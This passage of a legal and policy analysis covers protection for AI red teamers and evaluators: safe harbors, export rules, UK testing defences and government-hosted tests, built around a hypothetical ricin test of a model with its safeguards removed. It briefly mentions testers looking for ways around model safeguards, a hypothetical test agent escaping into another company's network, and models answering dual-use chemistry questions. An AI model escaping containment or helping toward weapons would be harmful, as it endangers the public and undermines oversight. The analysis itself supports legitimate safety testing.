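| Form | Who grants it | Who has to respect it | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | A developer | That developer | Injured people, prosecutors, export agencies |
| Charging policy | The Justice Department | Federal prosecutors, until the department changes it | Injured people, state prosecutors, export agencies |
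| Export exemption | BIS or DDTC | The agency, and prosecutors enforcing its rules | Injured people, prosecutors under other laws |
| Statute | Congress, Parliament or a state legislature | Everyone whose claims the statute covers | Other governments; for a state law, also federal authorities |

### Promises not to sue

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known proposal for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They objected that AI companies' terms of service forbade research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research from legal reprisals if the researcher followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's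 account from suspension. To stop abusers from posing as researchers, companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for accounts, or offer a transparent appeals process.

The paper's evidence of harm comes largely from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. It reports that some researchers chose milder subjects for fear of reprisals, such as studying a model's text instead of its more disturbing images. This is believable, but the discussions don't show how often it happens.

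Longpre and colleagues wrote about models already available to the public and expressly excluded pre-release testing. The London team needs such a promise less, because its contract already permits the dangerous questions. The promise would matter if the test went beyond what the contract covered, for example if an agent started probing an unlisted part of the developer's network. In the proposal, "indemnifying" research means protection from the company's own reprisals, not a promise to pay a poisoning victim.

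Developers have adopted parts of the safe harbor idea. In 2024, OpenAI widened its existing safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, under rules it sets. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt.

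The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most company policies. Companies that sign it agree not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators over their testing or their published findings, provided that the evaluators:

- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data;
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
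- do not use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

A developer that disliked a report on ricin might cite the condition on public safety. The London team would answer that it asked for the recipe only to score it, and then locked it away. A bigger problem is that the clause belongs to the code's measures on monitoring models after release, so a team testing an unreleased model can't be sure it applies. Evaluators also aren't parties to the code, and it is unclear whether they could enforce it in court. The London team would do better to copy the clause into its contract.

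A developer's promise affects criminal liability in one way, by authorising tests of the developer's own systems. The federal computer crime statute punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, so this permission removes an element of the crime. The developer cannot authorise access to another company's systems, such as Hugging Face's.

Otherwise these promises protect the tester only from the developer, and they give the developer no protection. A poisoning victim could still sue both, and the South African tester would still need a licence to read the production step. If police in London investigated the team under section 58, the promise would be useful only as evidence that the research was genuine.

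### What OpenAI asked the government for

In October 2025, Lehane asked the White House science office to arrange export-control relief, which only the government can grant. He wanted BIS and DDTC to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on CBRN and other sensitive subjects, or to confirm that companies didn't need them. Under a general authorisation, any company that met the terms could share answers subject to export controls without applying for a licence.

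This request's main condition is that the people involved be "vetted", but Lehane didn't specify who would vet them, which nationalities would qualify or what records anyone would keep. The agencies would find it hard to give the alternative, a confirmation that companies need no authorisation, because their current rules make no exception for safety work.

For child-safety testing, Lehane asked the Justice Department to give "responsible AI companies" immunity under tighter conditions. Companies would have to work under strict containment and follow protocols approved by the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section or by a reputable body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that receives reports of abuse images.

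A Justice Department promise not to prosecute would leave the law against possessing the images in place. A later administration could withdraw the promise for future tests, and state prosecutors could ignore it from the start. It would also be odd for a private charity to decide, in effect, which companies federal prosecutors leave alone. An outside evaluator might hold the same images as the developer that hired it, but it might not count as a "responsible AI company".

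Lehane also asked for liability protection for companies that voluntarily partner with CAISI. He gave the example of preemption, in which federal law would override state laws focused on the safety and security of frontier models. General negligence law doesn't focus on frontier models, so on a literal reading a poisoning victim could still sue. But he also complained about uncertainty from state liability regimes, and preemption was only an example, so OpenAI may have wanted broader protection.

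This is the weakest of the three requests. Under the submission's proposal, a company would get the protection by taking part, without having to pass a test or fix what CAISI finds. A developer could keep its protection even if it received a clear warning about ricin and changed nothing.

### An export exemption for biosecurity tests

Bloomfield and colleagues want much the same export relief as OpenAI, with more conditions. They propose a new licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. Both would also cover fixing the model after a test. They suggest limiting the relief to people from specified low-risk countries, and requiring organisations to have biosecurity protocols, screen their staff, submit to periodic audits, and keep records of each evaluation for the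 government to review. They want the agencies to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time, since developers usually run all of these together.

How much this would help the London team depends on which countries are listed. If the agencies listed the members of the Australia Group, the EAR exception would largely duplicate the treatment British and Canadian testers already get. It would help mainly with agents that this treatment excludes, and the South African tester would still need a licence. The ITAR exemption would make a bigger difference, because the British and Canadian testers could read the method for spreading ricin without waiting for DDTC. The agencies could include the South African tester by approving named individuals as well as countries.

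The condition on records conflicts with good security practice. BIS ordinarily requires exporters to keep export records for five years, but deleting a dangerous log soon after the test is one of the best ways to prevent its theft, and some developers promise to keep no log at all. The agencies could reduce the conflict by asking evaluators to keep the list of who read what and a sealed copy of the controlled passages, and letting them destroy the rest.

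A licence exception would not settle whether the US-person rule allows genuine evaluations, so Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to issue guidance. The guidance would confirm that the rule does allow them, explain which licences suit this work, and guarantee response times for applications.

Guidance is weaker than a regulation because an agency can revise it with little formal process. Still, prosecutors would struggle to prove a wilful violation by someone who had followed the agency's published advice.

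Agencies do write exemptions of this kind. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) describes the State Department's final rule of 30 December 2025 on the exemption for defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom. The department had issued an interim version in August 2024, so companies didn't have to wait for the final text. But Congress had ordered the department to create that exemption, and nobody has ordered one for AI tests. The arms export statute also restricts the department's power to exempt whole countries from licensing, which is another reason to build a testing exemption around approved organisations and people.

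### What the agencies have done

There is no public sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls or the Justice Department had granted any of these requests by early December 2026. The summary of BIS's November chip rule mentions no relief for safety testing.

The Commerce Department can change export controls quickly. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, before public comments. The department moved even faster in the summer, when Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported the end of controls that were less than three weeks old. A narrow exception for biosecurity tests would take less work, so lack of time doesn't explain its absence. Perhaps officials think that existing licences are enough, or perhaps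 no evaluator has given them a documented case of a test that the rules stopped.

For now, an evaluator can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a licence, or is likely to get one, for a given recipient, purpose and destination. The opinion doesn't oblige BIS to issue the licence later. It would be most useful on the US-person rule, because the facts of a typical test don't change much from one model to the next. It would be less useful for the model's answers, because nobody can describe them to BIS before the model has written them.

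### Britain's defence for authorised testers

The UK has gone further on illegal images. The original Crime and Policing Bill let the Home Secretary authorise tests only to investigate AI models that generate child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the government replaced that provision with a wider one. The responsible minister's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent alongside child abuse material. The government's reason, given in a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, is that without such tests developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

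Ministers choose who may test, through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister says that testers will work under mandatory safeguards and that the regulations may make it a crime to break the conditions. Authorisation settles in advance who qualifies for the defence, so an authorised tester wouldn't have to persuade a jury of their good faith. But a small evaluator without authorisation gets no protection from the defence, however careful it is.

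The same Act creates an offence that makes the defence more necessary. The Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that adapting, possessing or supplying a model optimised to create abuse images can bring up to five years in prison. The government says the offence targets offenders and not AI developers, but an evaluator might fine-tune an ordinary image model to learn how easily an offender could do it, and the result could be a model that the offence covers. The testing power lets ministers permit organisations to possess such a model for this kind of testing.

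The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence, and testers can't use the defence until ministers make the regulations. Under section 255, most of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers set. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. No regulations naming authorised testers appear to be public, so a tester in London should not yet rely on the defence.

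Even a working defence wouldn't cover the terrorism offence in section 58, so the team testing for toxins would still need a reasonable excuse. It would also bind only British authorities. If an authorised tester in London prompts an image model on a server in California, the illegal image may exist in California too, where the developer has no equivalent defence.

US federal law has no comparable exemption. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that states such as Arkansas exempt adversarial testing from their own laws against possessing this material, but these exemptions don't protect testers from federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, argues in the article for a narrow federal safe harbor. She thinks companies that sincerely want to improve their models may still face legal risk for trying.

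A bill to protect cloud companies that store abuse images for the police could be a template for a law on AI testing. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) summarises the bill, which moved from one chamber of Congress to the other in May 2026. The bill would protect a company from criminal charges and civil claims only if a law enforcement agency had hired it and it met specified security requirements. A testing law could similarly protect evaluators approved by the Justice Department. It would also have to settle whether testers must report every image that a model generates, since online services must report the abuse images they find.

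### Lessons from security research

People who look for flaws in software have long faced a similar problem, because finding a flaw can look like exploiting it. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring computer crime charges over good-faith security research. The department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

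This is a good definition to borrow. It depends on the purpose and design of the work, so a researcher doesn't lose protection merely because something went wrong. It also excludes someone who finds a flaw in order to blackmail the owner, whatever that person calls the work.

As it stands, the policy would do little for the London team because it concerns only the federal computer crime statute. A model's ability to explain ricin is not a security flaw in a computer, although a way past the model's safeguards might be one. The policy fits hacking tests better. If an evaluator's agent escaped and entered another company's network, prosecutors would consider how carefully the evaluator had designed the containment. But a defendant could not enforce the policy in court, and the other company could still sue.

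American law forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions every three years. Security researchers have had one for years. Supporters of AI research, including the Justice Department's computer crime section, backed a similar exemption for people who test generative models for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian declined to grant it in October 2024.

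The Librarian refused the exemption on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from account suspensions and terms of service, which an exemption from the law on digital locks could not change. The refusal is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that much ordinary prompting doesn't break a digital lock. The issue hardly arises for the London team, since the developer has removed the safeguards itself. But the refusal also shows that an exemption for evaluators helps only if it applies to the law that causes the problem.

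### State AI laws and certificates

The new state laws on frontier AI add duties but little legal protection. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its whistleblower protections cover only a developer's own employees who work on the risk of such incidents, not scientists at outside evaluators. It also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer can comply with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case.

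Summaries of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and of Illinois's SB 315 describe similar duties and mention no immunity for evaluators. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to have annual independent audits. An auditor can often check whether a company followed its own framework without prompting an unmitigated model. An auditor who does prompt one will face the same federal export rules as any other tester, because a state cannot waive them.

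California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by their models' outputs. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill didn't fully advance that year, and Fathom, the non-profit behind it, planned to return with a different form of legal protection.

The presumption may have been weaker than it sounds. In a negligence case the injured person already has to prove that the developer was careless, and a rebuttable presumption would still let them do so. Its main effect might have been on the jury, which would have heard that an approved body had certified the company.

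In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) oppose that model for a different reason. They support outside biosecurity evaluations but expect developers to seek out the body with the easiest requirements. They propose that CAISI write biosecurity standards after public consultation, and that a federal laboratory accreditation programme then approve evaluators to certify companies against those standards. This would help small developers, which may now look careless beside large rivals whose tests they can't afford to copy.

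Hopkins and colleagues expect such certificates to be strong evidence of due care and so to shield companies "effectively" from tort claims. They seem right about the evidence but overstate the protection, because a court can find that even an accepted practice was careless, as one did in the case of the tugboat without a radio. A certificate would also do little to protect a developer that ignored a danger discovered after the evaluator signed it.

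Certifying a model could increase the evaluator's own risk of liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. If the public relies on an evaluator's certificate, a person later injured with the model's help may sue the evaluator for certifying the model carelessly. An evaluator that reports its findings only to the developer faces less of this risk.

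Federal law may override some of these state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would do so for three years and would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk. Whether such a bill affected a poisoning victim's claim would depend on its wording. The Supreme Court has held that a preemption clause in a federal statute on medical devices blocks many injury claims under state law, but it has allowed similar claims over prescription drugs, for which Congress had written no such clause.

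### How wide the protection should be

The main argument against broad immunity is that it would make people less careful. If neither the non-profit nor the developer could be liable to victims, neither would have a financial reason to buy the secure document system in the earlier example, and the victims would bear the whole loss. Under an indemnity, whoever has to pay still has a financial reason to prevent the leak.

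Developers might also abuse broad immunity. A company could call ordinary product development "safety evaluation" so that its foreign engineers could work on pathogen data without licences. Approving organisations in advance and auditing them, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, would limit this. A company could also commission a short, easy test to qualify for protection and then release the model, which is a good reason not to let a test protect the developer's later decision to release.

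Narrow safe harbors and exemptions make the most sense where the law penalizes even careful testers. Negligence law already works somewhat like a safe harbor, since a tester who takes reasonable care owes the victim nothing. Civil export penalties and the ban on possessing child sexual abuse images apply however careful the tester is. In those areas, an exemption lets careful people do useful work without depriving an injured person of compensation.

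For the same reason, most of the weapons crimes probably need no exemption. An honest tester lacks the intent or knowledge that these crimes require, and an exemption would mainly give dishonest testers a defense to argue. The Atomic Energy Act is a possible exception, because its "reason to believe" standard is vaguer and a mistake could have very serious consequences. Instead of creating an exemption there, it may be better to leave the work to people with security clearances.

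Evaluators can fairly object that negligence law protects careful people only at the end of a lawsuit. A small non-profit could win its case and still close because of the legal bills, and it can't know beforehand what a jury will consider reasonable. Since 2018, Ohio has addressed a similar complaint about data breaches by giving businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against lawsuits that blame their security for the theft of personal information.

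A state could offer evaluators a similar defence against claims over stolen test records. It would have to list the required precautions, such as encrypting the log, recording who opens it and deleting it on schedule, and update the list as attackers improve. Victims would lose little, because courts would probably find that most evaluators that took these precautions had been careful anyway. The defence should not cover an evaluator that ignored a specific warning, or a developer that failed to check who was receiving the model.

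## Testing hosted by governments

An evaluator can also reduce its legal exposure by letting a government run the test or by running it on government premises. Agencies already have staff and buildings cleared for weapons secrets, so evaluators can do this without waiting for a new exemption.

### Three ways to host a test

The simplest way for government employees to test a model is to prompt it through the developer's API, as any outside tester would. They read the answers, but the model still runs on the developer's servers.

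A developer can instead install the model on a government agency's computers, including classified ones. The agency then controls the log, and the developer may never see the model's most dangerous answers. But the agency has to guard a copy of the weights.

Private evaluators can also work inside a government facility, on its equipment and under its rules. The agency gets the help of outside experts, and the test log stays at the facility. The evaluators' legal protection depends on whether they are there as employees, contractors or guests.

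### What governments have tested

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Later that year, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development before the models were released. In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards so that UK AISI could look for ways around OpenAI's biological protections.

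On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements continue under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft also signed an agreement with Britain, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with CAISI and UK AISI to test its frontier models and safeguards.

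The public knows little about the terms. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of the May agreements from its website that same month without explanation. CAISI has since changed its official name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Of the AI tests that governments host in classified settings, those for nuclear risks have the longest history. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude with Anthropic in 2024. Its specialists then wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic's uncleared engineers, so the company could fix its safeguards without receiving the secrets behind the list. The engineers used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations,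 which was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

In July 2024 the department's Los Alamos laboratory announced a project with OpenAI that would use harmless tasks to measure how much GPT-4o helped people with laboratory biology. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. At least one leading developer has therefore been willing to put a closed model on government machines, although scientists were to use those models for research and not to test them.

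There seems to be no public example of a private evaluator testing a frontier model that lacks safeguards inside a government facility. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the closest arrangement, which is between CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. They work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between federal laboratories and outsiders. Their first product is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

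Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. Their average accuracy was roughly 50%, and the best model reached 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's experts wrote the questions. A similar division of labour could work for more sensitive tests, with private experts writing the questions and officials reading the answers.

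### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate route. As published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works in three steps:

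1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Officials finished the framework for testing AI models in August, but the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know.

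People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them.

Various officials take part in the reviews, but no single agency leads them. The NSA has the most clearly defined power, because its director decides which models qualify. The order gives Commerce, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. In October Trump added a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The force's role in testing models, if any, isn't public.

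The framework would be of little use for a ricin test. The classified benchmarks measure hacking, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which probably means with the safeguards on. CAISI's own agreements suit CBRN tests better.

The order also gives developers and testers no immunity for taking part, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it mentions no exception for tests that go wrong.

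### Making federal tests compulsory

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security's analysis argues that the president could not have imposed it without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before deploying them and hand over material such as code and weights on request. A developer that refused could face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

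OpenAI, which had earlier sought liability relief for CAISI's voluntary partners, proposed in June 2026 that CAISI's evaluations become mandatory. OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that federal tests are unworkable, although large developers can afford them more easily than their smaller rivals can.

If a statute required a developer to give officials a model without safeguards, a poisoning victim who sued the developer would struggle to argue that sharing the model was careless in itself. The victim could still claim that the developer sent the weights insecurely or ignored what the officials found. The statute would not help private evaluators unless it mentioned them.

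### Secrets and criminal law

Government hosting helps most with Restricted Data. A cleared official who needs the information for the job can lawfully read a nuclear weapon design on a system approved for such data. A private tester who had the same design would have to rely on the Atomic Energy Act's "reason to believe" standard.

When a model is tested for knowledge of nuclear weapons, the security of the computer matters as much as the tester's clearance. If a cleared scientist gets a correct weapon design from the model through an ordinary API, a copy may remain on a commercial server that uncleared engineers can reach. The model therefore needs to run on government machines, or at least on classified ones.

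For most other weapons crimes, official status mainly makes innocence easier to prove, because an agency's written test plan is convincing evidence that nobody intended harm. A UK AISI scientist who opens a model's answer about a toxin still needs a reasonable excuse under section 58, but doing an assigned government job is about as strong an excuse as anyone could have.

A private scientist who acts at an agency's request can sometimes plead public authority, a defence that officials authorised the conduct. American courts generally require that the official actually had the power to authorise it, and an employee of a testing centre has no obvious power to permit a crime. The federal ban on possessing child sexual abuse images also contains no exception for government testers. Police and prosecutors handle such images in criminal cases, but a CAISI chemist testing a model would not be working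 on a criminal case. Even in a federal building, the test would therefore be legally safe only with the Justice Department's involvement and probably a change in the law.

### Export controls inside the building

The developer needs no export licence if everyone present is a US person, but a foreign specialist still counts as a foreign person when the testing takes place in a federal building. Both sets of export rules exempt some transfers that an American agency makes or directs, so an agency could occasionally bring in a foreign expert without the usual licence. Its lawyers would have to confirm that an exemption covered both the expert and the information being shared, and the building's security rules might still keep the expert out.

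### Claims against the government

If a thief steals the log from an agency, the victim can't sue as freely as they could sue a company. The United States is immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 Congress agreed that people could sue over the carelessness of federal employees at work, subject to several limits:

- The victim must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years.
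- A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.
- Strict liability doesn't apply, so the victim must prove fault.
- The government isn't liable for injuries suffered abroad. Someone poisoned in London couldn't recover from it even if the log leaked from California.
- The government isn't liable for choices that involve judgment about policy.

The exception for policy choices would probably cause the most argument. It probably protects an agency's decision to test ricin questions, or to spend its budget on guards instead of software. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court ruled that the exception does not apply when officials break a specific mandatory rule. If the agency's own manual required encryption and an employee left the log unencrypted, the victim could sue.

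The *Stevens* anthrax case, which established a duty to guard dangerous germs, was a suit against the United States over security at an Army laboratory. The government settled it for $2.5 million in 2011. Victims of a government leak can therefore recover some compensation, though it would probably be less than they could get from a wealthy developer and harder to obtain.

Federal employees are better protected from lawsuits than the agency. When one of them carelessly injures someone while doing their job, the government generally replaces them as the defendant, and the victim can't sue them personally. Some American non-profits can lend a scientist to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the loaned scientist counts as a federal employee for this purpose. A small evaluator might find this protection more valuable than any indemnity it could negotiate.

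British ministers and agencies have less protection from lawsuits than their US counterparts. Since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people have been able to sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. Courts are still reluctant to question policy decisions, but someone harmed by the theft of a test log from UK AISI would face fewer procedural barriers than someone harmed by a similar theft from a US agency.

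### When a contractor shares the protection

A contractor isn't a federal employee, even when working in a federal building. Private companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the scientists there are usually contractors' employees.

Contractors have a narrower defence, which dates from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940). A landowner complained that a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away his land. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable for doing what the government had validly authorised. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the court refused to protect a marketing firm accused of sending Navy recruitment messages to people who hadn't agreed to receive them. It held that the government's immunity doesn't cover a contractor that violates both the law and its instructions.

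Suppose CAISI hires the London non-profit and tells it exactly how to store the log. The non-profit has a good defence if it follows the instructions and a thief steals the log because the method was poor, but it has no defence if a team member copies the log to a personal laptop.

Vague government instructions give an evaluator weak protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the court protected suppliers from claims over a design only if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about. Although the case was about equipment, an evaluator can learn from it by asking for detailed written security rules and reporting any weakness it notices in them.

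A research partner may not qualify. Under a CRADA each side contributes to a joint project, so it is harder to argue that the partner was merely carrying out the government's orders. A developer that just lends CAISI a model has an even weaker case, because it is testing its own product rather than doing the government's work. It would have to defend itself under ordinary negligence law, though it could fairly argue that a federal agency seemed likely to handle the model carefully.

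### Freedom of information requests

Material that a developer gives to an agency can become a government record, and anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Several exemptions make disclosure of a dangerous transcript unlikely. Agencies can withhold confidential business information and properly classified information, and the classification rules expressly cover the development and use of weapons of mass destruction.

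In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information qualifies as confidential, and so exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer should therefore mark its files as confidential and get that promise in writing. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) gives firmer protection, because the statute that governs it bars disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and lets the agency withhold certain joint results for up to five years. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can also be prosecuted.

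It is less clear that these exemptions cover an unclassified ricin transcript. A recipe isn't obviously business information, although a developer could argue that it reveals how the model performs without safeguards. The safest course is for the agency to decide on classification before the test and keep only the parts of the transcript it needs.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has similar exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence. For commercial interests, officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. Neither country's exemptions prevent a court from ordering the government to produce a document in a lawsuit.

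### Problems that hosting leaves

UK AISI is a government body, but American export rules still treat it as a foreign recipient. License Exception GOV may cover some of its official work, but not the method for spreading ricin. It is not publicly known whether the new framework lets developers share covered models with allied governments before release, and Axios and Conner both list this as an open question. Britain also depends on developers' cooperation, as shown when Anthropic decided not to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch.

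Independent groups could lose access if developers come to see a government test as sufficient. The order's 30-day period comes before release to "other trusted partners". If an outside evaluator counts as a trusted partner, it might have to wait until the government has finished, and companies hurrying to launch may leave it only a few days for testing.

CAISI is also small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days in April, his replacement left after a few months, and the acting director also runs NIST. With this budget and turnover, CAISI can't repeat every test that private evaluators now do, especially when several models are released in the same month.

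CAISI's results have become harder to see since June, when the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models. Politicians from both parties objected. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), sent by a Republican senator to two White House officials, raised the issue that month. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the ban.

Secrecy can also make it harder for victims to sue. If the government classifies a report warning that a model could teach novices to make ricin, it can ask a court to keep the report out of a victim's case under the state secrets privilege. The developer might then escape liability for ignoring the warning because the victim can't show it to a jury. An unclassified summary of when and how seriously officials warned the developer would avoid much of this problem without revealing how to make ricin.

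### Testing and restricting in one department

The Commerce Department runs both CAISI, which tests models, and BIS, which can restrict them and fine people for export violations. This gives developers and evaluators a reason to share less than a good test needs. If a developer lets CAISI find a serious weakness, the department could use the finding to justify an is-informed letter restricting the model. An evaluator that mentions a foreign colleague's access to the log is disclosing it to the department that can fine people for unlicensed access.

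The events of June are only weak evidence that tests lead to restrictions. The warning that preceded Commerce's order against Anthropic came from Amazon, and CAISI's researchers reportedly thought well of the safeguards. But a cautious lawyer would worry more about OpenAI's experience two weeks later. After OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, the officials asked for a limited launch on 26 June, and the company agreed. Officials approved the full release in July.

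The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses these events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. The group persistently criticizes the president, but OpenAI's announcement confirms the request. "Licensing" may be too strong a word for a system with no formal penalty for staying out, though few companies would feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic.

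One reply is that regulators often test what they regulate. ABC News gives the example of the federal road safety agency, which sets safety standards and runs its own crash tests. Unlike CAISI, which currently publishes nothing, that agency publishes its crash results, and a statute governs when it can order a recall. CAISI has been asked to report informally to a White House office, and no court has confirmed its parent department's power over the use of models.

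Some tests need knowledge that only governments have. Only specialists with security clearances can score a model's attempt at a warhead design, and the same may be true of attempts at some hacking techniques that intelligence agencies keep secret. This is a strong reason for governments to host the testing of models on nuclear weapons design, but a weaker one for toxins, where much of the expertise is in universities and non-profits.

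Government-hosted testing doesn't require the testers and the export officials to share a department. UK AISI belongs to the science department, while the business and trade department handles export licences. Congress could likewise put CAISI and BIS in separate departments, or forbid CAISI to pass test results to BIS except in an emergency. Such a barrier would make developers more candid, but officials would sometimes learn of a real danger late.

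### The ricin test in a federal facility

Suppose CAISI hires the London non-profit to repeat its ricin test on government computers in a secure federal facility near San Francisco. The American tester types the prompts under written instructions. Her British, Canadian and South African colleagues write the questions beforehand and receive only scores, while the log stays in the facility.

| Exposure | Private test | Test in the facility |
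|---|---|---|
| Foreign colleagues see controlled passages | Licence needed for some people and passages | Removed, because only US persons see the answers |
| British terrorism law | London staff need a reasonable excuse | Removed for staff who receive only scores |
| A thief steals the log and poisons someone | Victim can sue the non-profit, the developer or both | Victim mainly has to sue the United States, within the limits on such suits |
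| The American tester breaks the security rules | Non-profit may be liable | Non-profit may still be liable |
| Answers contain Restricted Data | Criminal risk for anyone who shares them | Lawful only for cleared staff on an approved system |
| A letter like June's bars foreign access | Test stops | Agency can continue with American staff |
| Someone misuses the released model | Developer may be liable | No change |

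The American tester still has to be careful when she reports to her employer in London, because describing the production step would be an export. The contract should name a CAISI official who checks everything she sends.

The test would also be somewhat worse, because the South African toxin specialist couldn't see the model's suspicious answers or suggest the next question. CAISI could apply for a licence for her in advance, or find an American with the same expertise. If it can do neither, the team has to decide whether the legal protection is worth losing her questions.
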